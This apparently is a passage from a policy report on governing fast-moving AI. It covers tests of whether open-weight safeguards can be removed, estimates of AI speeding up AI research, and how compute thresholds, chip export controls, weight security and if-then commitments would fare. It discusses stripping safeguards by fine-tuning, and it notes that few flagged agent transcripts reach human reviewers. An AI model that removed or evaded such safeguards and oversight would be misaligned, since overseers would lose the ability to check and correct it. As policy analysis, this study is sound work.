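The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It is unclear how much removable safeguards contributed to the rise. More durable refusals would probably have stopped only some of these attacks, because testing a network's defences is a legitimate job that a model may help with even when its safeguards are intact, and some of the attackers were using resold access instead of running the weights themselves.

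### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful test would measure how much it costs to remove the safeguards from a large model trained on filtered data. Independent teams would get budgets such as $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million, and could tamper with the model in any way, including by giving it documents. Other experts would estimate the cost of getting the same help elsewhere. If restoring the model's ability to help cost more than that for several generations of models, the safeguards would count as durable. If a team could restore it for $1,000, they would count as removable by almost any attacker.

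Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. There is also no standard procedure for these tests, so defences are hard to compare. Testers should use the exact file the developer plans to publish, given the losses Proud and Fram found when saving a model.

Researchers could give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same search tools and compare them on long, realistic tasks. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If the filtered model did just as well, filtering would offer little protection against anyone with an internet connection. Researchers would also need to repeat the filtering experiments with much larger models, which might work out dangerous facts from harmless text.

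A new laboratory trial could separate the effect of a model's safeguards from the model's underlying ability. It would use harmless tasks and current models, under secure conditions. One group of volunteers would have no AI, a second would have an open-weight model with its safeguards intact, and a third would have the same model with its safeguards removed. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much the model helps without safeguards, and comparing it with the second would show how much of that help the safeguards prevented.

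## Will AI speed up AI research faster than institutions can react?

Governments can prepare for a dangerous AI ability only if they have enough time before it arrives. If an ability is four years away and a law to deal with it takes three years to write and enforce, the law will be ready a year early. If AI research goes twice as fast, the ability will arrive in two years, a year before the law.

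Whether progress counts as rapid depends on the speed of institutions as well as the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a data centre full of systems with the ability of geniuses. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, but the European Union's timeline of three years and four months for its stand-alone high-risk duties supports his point that legislation is slow.

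### How the feedback loop works

Each generation of AI can do more of the research that produces the next one. This feedback loop doesn't need new chips, because researchers can also improve software efficiency, which is the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. For example, a training method that produces the same model with half the computation doubles software efficiency.

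Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. A simple model represents this with one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, so effort grows in step with efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

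Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but AI supplies the effort twice as fast. So each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, the result is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, the result is 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last and progress slows down. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months, an invented figure.

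| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% more | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% more | 12.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% less | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 | 39% less | 1.3 years |

Software efficiency would double about eleven times over three years and four months if r were 1.2, but fewer than five times if r were 0.8.

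The model can't be right indefinitely, because with r at 1.2 it predicts infinite efficiency after about four years and seven months. There must be some limit to how good software can get, and r may fall as researchers approach it. The loop is also weaker while people still do part of the research, because their numbers don't double whenever software improves.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past gains in software efficiency with the growth in research effort behind them. If total effort doubled three times while efficiency doubled four times, r would be about 1.3. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reviewed evidence of this kind and concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

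Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

These odds depend heavily on the authors' judgement, because their range for r allows both a loop that dies out almost at once and one that completes ten doublings in 15 months. Historical data are also hard to interpret. Researchers' computing power grew over the same period, so some of the gains credited to their effort may have come from bigger experiments.

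### Does computing power hold research back?

Ten times as many researchers might not make AI research ten times as fast, because they need chips to test their ideas. Similarly, a bakery with one oven won't make ten times as much bread by hiring ten times as many bakers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra chips. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

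A standard formula shows how much this matters. If L is research labour and C is computing power, both relative to today, and the two start out equally important, then:

speed of research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table keeps computing power fixed (C = 1) and uses the limiting forms of the formula when σ is 0 or 1.

| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour |
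|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, a measure of how easily research labor can substitute for computing power, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which suggests that AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without many more chips. A different specification gave an estimate close to zero, which suggests that a shortage of chips would hold them back.

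The two specifications assume researchers need different things. The baseline counts all the computing power available for research. The alternative counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, which get bigger every year. If a company gets ten times as much computing power for research, but each of these experiments also needs ten times as much, the company can't run any more of them.

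Which specification is better depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they predict it well, AI researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. Otherwise, they have to wait for chips to run larger experiments. Data from four companies over ten years isn't enough to decide this.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a related argument about experiments in the physical world, using simulated agents that made progress by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but each test took the same time for every agent. A superintelligent agent deliberately picked a productive hypothesis 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary agent, so it could be at most nine times as fast.

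Luuk also made physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones. Even an agent that always chose well needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Required approvals slowed intelligent agents the most, since they spent little time on anything else. In the digital setting, approvals cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

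This is a good reason to doubt that very intelligent AI would produce new drugs or factories within days. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI itself, because most AI research is digital, and Luuk acknowledges that digital fields are an exception. But training a large model still takes time, somewhat like a slow physical test.

### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated the share of the company's own research that AI was doing. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

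By this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A month later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

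Neither percentage measures how fast AI is improving. The parts of a project that nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with the remaining work, or smaller if supervising Claude takes a lot of time. The grades might also be too generous, because Claude is grading its own work.

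The amount of code written is an even less direct measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reported that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that an eightfold increase in code could multiply each researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work.

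Research also depends on computing power. Kwa calculates the overall speed-up as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If computing power stays the same, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if staff now ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves.

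Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI are not much better. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Kwa recalls a METR trial in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff, but the trial shows that such estimates can be far off.

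### A direct estimate of the pace

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they measured progress mainly with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

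This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest.

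Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but the public version of the assessment omits the analysis behind this conclusion.

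Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double.
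2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports have been wrong before. Applying Kwa's calculation to the 45-fold increase in code implies that researchers' output rose 6.7 times and that the overall speed-up was about 2.8 times, which is at the top of METR's confidence interval. Much of the extra code may therefore be worth little.

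One year of faster AI research can't show whether the pace has settled at a higher level or will keep rising into an explosion. If it stayed at 1.9 times the old rate, three years and four months would bring a little over six years' worth of progress, which legislatures would find difficult but could plan for. If it kept rising, any rule based on the latest models would soon be out of date.

Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how fast AI will reach a series of milestones. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's finding suggests that this correction may have gone too far.

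In 2026 AI Futures Project reported that its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group writes that it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. Going from automated coding in mid-2028 to superintelligence in 2030 would take roughly two years, about as long as the EU took to get from passing its AI Act to postponing part of it. But the group also says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within "the next 1 to 10 years", a range wide enough to include fairly gradual progress.

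### Why change may still be gradual

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the change will be gradual, because its pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. A hospital, for example, has to retrain staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can rely on a new system.

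They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Anthropic's own results fit this description. In one test, Claude had to make a small training program run faster, and its average speed-up rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in less than a year. In another, teams of Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on an AI safety problem. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

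Claude's judgement in research is less impressive than the 64% figure from Anthropic's experiment suggests. For that experiment, Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen a poor direction. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested a better next step only about 20% of the time. If good judgement can't come from more chips and data, people will continue to limit the pace of AI research.

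Organisational constraints already limit how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. Anthropic's engineers produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and staff have more ideas than the company can pursue. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to lag behind its researchers' growing output of code and experiments. Its staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

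But a company can remove some of these bottlenecks by checking less, and competition gives it a reason to. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026. Automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 of their transcripts a week, and IT之家 reports that only about 50 reach a human reviewer. Reviewing so few transcripts can't slow the agents down much. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation could widen the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

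The argument about organisations is also much stronger for some effects than for others. Employers have to reorganise before AI can replace many workers, so slow change gives those workers some protection. A criminal who uses AI to break into a network doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks over only about two months. A developer could also lose control of a model before most of the economy had started using it.

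If human institutions limit how fast AI changes society, they also limit how fast governments can respond to harm, because regulators, legislatures and courts are slow too. Chan and colleagues point out that rapid progress could push officials into making hasty rules, but it could also make reform more urgent and give officials better forecasting tools.

The evidence as a whole makes a period of unusually fast progress likely, at least on tasks that a computer can check, but it doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating. A government should probably plan for security risks as if AI could improve itself rapidly, while expecting slower change in most workplaces.

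### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be METR's estimate repeated every few months at several companies, since one company's result could be a quirk of its models or benchmarks. The feedback loop would look weak if the pace settled at about twice the old rate, and strong if it went from two times to four and then to eight.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of AI labour from the effect of more chips. They could estimate r better if developers reported how much computation they need to reach a fixed level of ability, and how much labour and computing power they spend on research. A company could test whether chips are the bottleneck by giving similar research teams different computing budgets and comparing their progress. It could also publish how often ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which would help decide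 between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

A randomised trial would be the best way to measure how much AI helps researchers, but it is becoming impractical. Kwa reports that METR could not run one because developers so strongly preferred to use AI. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how their spending shifts from staff to chips. Each measure is imperfect, but if they all moved together, that would be hard to explain without real automation.

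*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. On one reading of Anthropic's figures, the company is about halfway to that threshold, at 26%, but if work that Claude collaborates on also counts, it passed the threshold long ago. Any rule triggered by such a figure would first need to define precisely what counts as automated. Full automation would be too late a signal because research could accelerate substantially before then, as METR (2026) argued in objecting to an earlier Anthropic risk report.

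Governments would also have to measure how fast they react. They could record how long they take to go from a worrying test result to a binding decision, and practise with invented results to find the delays. If a decision takes nine months and the leading models change completely in six, progress is too fast for that government, whatever the value of r. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. More frequent assessments would require companies to share data they now keep secret. Chan and colleagues suggest letting companies report it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

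## Which controls on chips, training and weights fail under one answer?

Governments can control AI most easily where it depends on something they can count or guard, such as advanced chips, a huge training run or the file holding a model's weights. Four common policies use this kind of control, and each relies on an assumption about the technology that one answer to the three technical questions undermines more than any other. The verdicts in the table are reasoned judgements, not measurements.

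| Policy | What it assumes | Most damaging answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Models trained with more computation are more dangerous | Rapid self-improvement |
| Chip export controls | A rival needs many advanced chips and can't get them elsewhere | Low running costs |
| Security for weights | A thief who gets the weights gets most of the model's value | High running costs |
| Limits on open-weight release | Users can strip the safeguards from a published model | Durable safeguards |

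### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold lets legislators regulate a handful of large developers without burdening everyone else. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's current AI safety law, SB 53, combines a threshold of 10^26 with a test of the company's revenue.

These lines miss any ability a model gains after training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's figure, and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual amount of inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Inference has gone up tenfold four times, so:

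10^24 × 10^(0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8

The model would perform like one trained with about 630 times as much computation, well above both thresholds, but the law would still treat it as a 10^24 model. Ord puts the equivalent training computation at about 10^27. The estimates behind the rule give a range of 10^26 to 10^28, and even the lowest is ten times the EU's threshold.

This loophole matters more for a few difficult questions than for mass use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent (an invented price), an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs $100. Someone who needs ten excellent answers can pay that, but a company can't pay it for millions of customers. Performance also tends to level off as inference grows, although Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Heavily trained models will probably still be the most capable,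 because they benefit from extra inference too.

Low running costs cause a different problem, because an efficient model may also be cheap to train. In the summer of 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and the later training that taught the model to reason, but those would have had to cost more than $94 million for the bill to cover R1.

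Whether safeguards are durable makes less difference. Missing a dangerous model is worse if users can remove its safeguards, but that doesn't change how likely a threshold is to catch it.

Rapid self-improvement would weaken compute thresholds the most. If software efficiency doubles every six months, developers can reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation after about 20 months. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take 10^25, which is the EU's threshold. If efficiency doubled every two months, the same tenfold reduction would take less than seven months. The EU needed more than eight months just to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems.

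A developer whose AI was improving this quickly would also do much of its most important work with unreleased models. According to Ord, the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. A company could therefore use a far more capable model for its own research without any regulator examining it.

### Repairs to the thresholds

Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers and update the definition regularly. Amending the $100 million cost limit in SB 1047 would have required a new bill, which could have taken many months. Earlier versions of the bill allowed a more flexible definition, but legislators probably added the limit to assure start-ups that the law would apply only to very large businesses. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures, and suggest limiting agencies'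 powers and keeping them under close political oversight.

The EU's law is already partly flexible. Its AI Office can revise much of the definition of a high-risk general-purpose model, but the choice to regulate models rather than companies is written into the law itself. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies an existing model has made a new one that carries its own duties.

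A law could also include a second, lower threshold. Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 operations, as well as those above 10^24 that developers have trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover the model in the example but make the law more complicated. Regulators could also test what models can do when given a lot of inference compute. Ord thinks the EU's law would allow a threshold based on ability, but SB 53 would not.

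Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules about models will become less effective as more progress comes from improvements outside the underlying model, which they call "non-model gains". Inference is one source. For example, a new method for combining many attempts at a problem let a model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

Tools and surrounding software can also make a model more capable. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once someone publishes the design of such a system, others can copy it for free. Governments could also combine a model with secret data or equipment that its developer has never seen and so couldn't include in its tests. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised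 data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training would have.

Critics can reply that the underlying model still limits what tools and inference can achieve. Many of the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues, who want to add to the existing rules rather than replace them, answer that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results with them, even if the best models stay ahead. This answer is convincing for misuse, where an attacker needs a model that is good enough, but less convincing for a race between countries, where being slightly behind may matter a great deal.

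They also discuss regulating every company that spends more than a set amount on AI, including its unreleased models and the software it builds around them. This helps with the threshold's worst failure, because a company with rapidly improving AI still has staff, offices and a budget that a regulator can find. But it works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can modify, and licensing could protect large companies from new competitors.

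Cloud companies could also watch for customers who use unusual amounts of inference on tasks such as searching for security flaws. Goemans and colleagues doubt that such use would always stand out, and privacy law may prevent closer inspection. Neither measure would help much if running costs were low enough for people to build dangerous systems on their own machines.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. High running costs make these restrictions more effective, because a rival that builds or steals a good model still needs chips to run it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run about nine times as many AI workers if both countries' models were equally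 good. Parrack also estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast.

Efficient models weaken chip controls. Suppose a hostile agency wants 90,000 AI agents for a hacking campaign but has enough chips for only 10,000 (invented figures). If a new model did the same work with a tenth of the computation, the agency could run 100,000. The United States could use the new model too and keep its ninefold advantage, but the agency would still have enough agents for its campaign. Efficiency gaps of this size already exist. Li and Bye found that DeepSeek V4 Pro could do at least 11 times as much work as the top agents on the same chips.

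Ord thinks high running costs could also weaken the controls. A big training run needs many chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many smaller data centres, which are harder for governments to monitor. This is a good reason to expect more smuggling and renting. But spreading inference out doesn't reduce the number of chips a country needs, so high running costs probably make the controls both more valuable and harder to enforce.

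The answers to the other two questions matter less. If safeguards can be removed, a shortage of chips may be the last obstacle for a state that has stolen a model's weights, but it won't stop a small group that needs only a few chips. If self-improvement is rapid, a large advantage in computing power over the next few years could be decisive, unless better software quickly reduces the need for chips. If progress is gradual, China has more time to make its own chips.

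The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would deny licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Since January, officials have considered each application separately. Among other conditions, a seller's shipments of a given chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter, then stopped shipping them. The company didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

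Chinese developers could rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In November the government issued a rule to close this loophole. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that sellers now also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The government used a procedure that skips the usual public consultation. Export controls can therefore change much faster than ordinary legislation, which is useful if AI is improving quickly.

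### What the chip controls have achieved

The United States leads China by much more in chips than in models. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from November 2026, puts US computing power at about seven times China's, but the lead of top US developers at only six to nine months. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* reported in July 2026 that the gap in models was shrinking.

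Export controls aren't the only reason for the American lead either. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to limited money as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The November rule may have a larger effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the government and American AI companies are restricting methods Chinese developers have long relied on. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions limit access to chips in the short term but also give Beijing another reason to develop its own. It is too early to see the effect on Chinese models.

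China's own chips are still a long way behind. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if Huawei made 4 million AI chips in 2027, which it considers a very aggressive assumption, they would provide only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year. But forecasts for 2030 vary a lot. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies:

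| US policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent computing power from big American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls make a big difference if Chinese chipmaking stays weak and a much smaller one if it doesn't. Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's push for self-reliance. If strict controls made Chinese chipmaking grow quickly, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030, the same as under the looser policy with slow Chinese growth. On these estimates, strict controls would still double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12. They therefore look best to people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly in the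 next few years.

The American Action Forum points out that export controls also cost American companies sales, and that foreign suppliers can replace those companies if allies have looser rules. The lost sales matter less while chips are scarce, because every chip sold to China is one that American and allied companies can't buy (CNAS, 2026).

### Security for weights

Protecting weights is most valuable when a model is cheap to run and its safeguards are easy to remove, because a thief can then afford to run the stolen model and make it answer requests it would have refused. Durable safeguards would make theft less useful to criminals, but a government might still pay a great deal to remove them.

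This policy does worst when running costs are high, because theft then saves only a small part of the total cost. Even then, it doesn't fail badly. The developer spends money on security and inconveniences its staff for less benefit than it expected, but the public loses very little. Distillation may also make the high costs temporary.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying research secrets or training on the answers of American models. Rapid self-improvement makes the loss larger. If a developer is seven months ahead and progress is 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, a thief gains about 13 months' worth of progress at the old rate. A thief with enough chips could then have the stolen model do AI research. A thief without enough chips would benefit for less time than before, because the model would soon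 be out of date.

Good security takes time to build, so it may not be ready if AI progress is rapid. Parrack argues, citing a 2024 RAND study, that leading developers are not on course to protect their weights against a hostile state and would probably need government help to do so.

Even perfect security wouldn't keep a model's abilities secret indefinitely. A rival can train its own model on the answers a company sells to customers, without seeing the weights. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt Chinese efforts to do this, and would benefit commercially if it did. Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones within months. If progress is gradual, security therefore gives defenders time to prepare, but not a permanent advantage.

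The US government briefly tried to regulate weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the government began to withdraw the rule four months later and told officials not to enforce it. Such a rule can stop a company from knowingly sending weights abroad, but it doesn't stop hackers from stealing them. A separate proposal came closer to addressing theft by requiring developers to report how they protect their weights, but according to Winter and Bullock, the government abandoned it too.

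### Limits on open-weight release

A ban on publishing capable models gives up their benefits for research, adaptation and privacy, and it provides little protection if safeguards turn out to be durable. But if people can remove the safeguards, publishing a dangerous model does harm that no later law can undo. The harm is worse if the model is cheap to run, because more people can use it without its safeguards. Rapid self-improvement also leaves defenders less time to prepare.

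A government can repeal a ban on publishing a model's weights but can't recall the weights once they are published, so a temporary ban is much easier to justify than a permanent one. Suppose publishing a model is worth 10 a year if its safeguards are durable and causes a single loss of 100 if they are removable (invented figures), and that tests will show which is true within a year. Compared with publishing now, a one-year ban gives up 10 if the safeguards are durable and avoids a loss of 100 if they are removable, so the ban is better if the chance that they are removable is above about 9%. A ten-year ban that stayed in place regardless of the test results would give up 100 if the safeguards are durable, so that chance would have to be above 50%.

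The limit could also depend directly on the tests. A regulator could allow developers to publish any model whose safeguards independent testers had failed to remove within a set budget. Developers would then have a reason to make safeguards more durable, and the rule would restrict fewer models as they succeeded. However, a model might pass the tests and then fail against a method the testers hadn't thought of.

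None of these limits binds developers in other countries. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, a national ban has delayed the harm by only six months. That may be long enough to fix some software flaws, but the country's own developers may lose users to the foreign model. Limits on closed models raise a similar worry. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) describes how an export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks before it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model.

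China is now considering its own controls. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) describes a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters must register these technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

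As drafted, the controls would probably let most Chinese open-weight releases continue, so people in a country with a ban could still download capable models from China. But officials can refuse even a simplified licence, and China's commerce ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. If Beijing used them to hold back models whose safeguards were easy to remove, limits in other countries would achieve much more.

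## Can rules that wait for warning signs act in time?

An if-then commitment applies directly to an ability that governments fear, such as helping a novice build a weapon, whereas limits on chips, computation and weights are indirect. A company or legislature defines the ability, requires tests for it, and states in advance which safeguards a model must have if the tests find it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even development, until they are.

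People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment without agreeing on any probabilities. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect the commitment to bring strict safeguards soon, while someone who expects none for decades will expect it to require little more than some testing.

### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

The Carnegie Endowment gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The warning sign, or tripwire, is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if it reliably withholds this advice, even from a determined user. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even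 keep it.

The ideal test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could build the weapon. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so testers might instead ask volunteers to do similar work with a harmless microbe or, more cheaply, ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions probably can't do the hard task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

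By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks along these lines. OpenAI, for example, rates its models' abilities in areas such as biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, and requires stronger safeguards at the levels it calls "High" and "Critical".

### The timing condition

An if-then commitment prevents harm only if the warning comes early enough:

time from warning to danger > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

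Detecting a warning sign includes waiting for the next round of tests and running them. Deciding means that executives or regulators accept the result and order a response. Acting means building the safeguards and putting them into use.

Suppose a model passes a set of biology questions, and a model that could really help a novice build a weapon is 18 months away at the current pace of progress. In the gradual case, that pace continues. In the rapid case, progress is three times as fast, but people take just as long to respond. These figures are invented.

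| Stage | Gradual self-improvement | Rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| From warning to danger | 18 months | 6 months |
| Detect | 2 months | 2 months |
| Decide | 3 months | 3 months |
| Act | 7 months | 7 months |
| Result | 6 months to spare | 6 months late |

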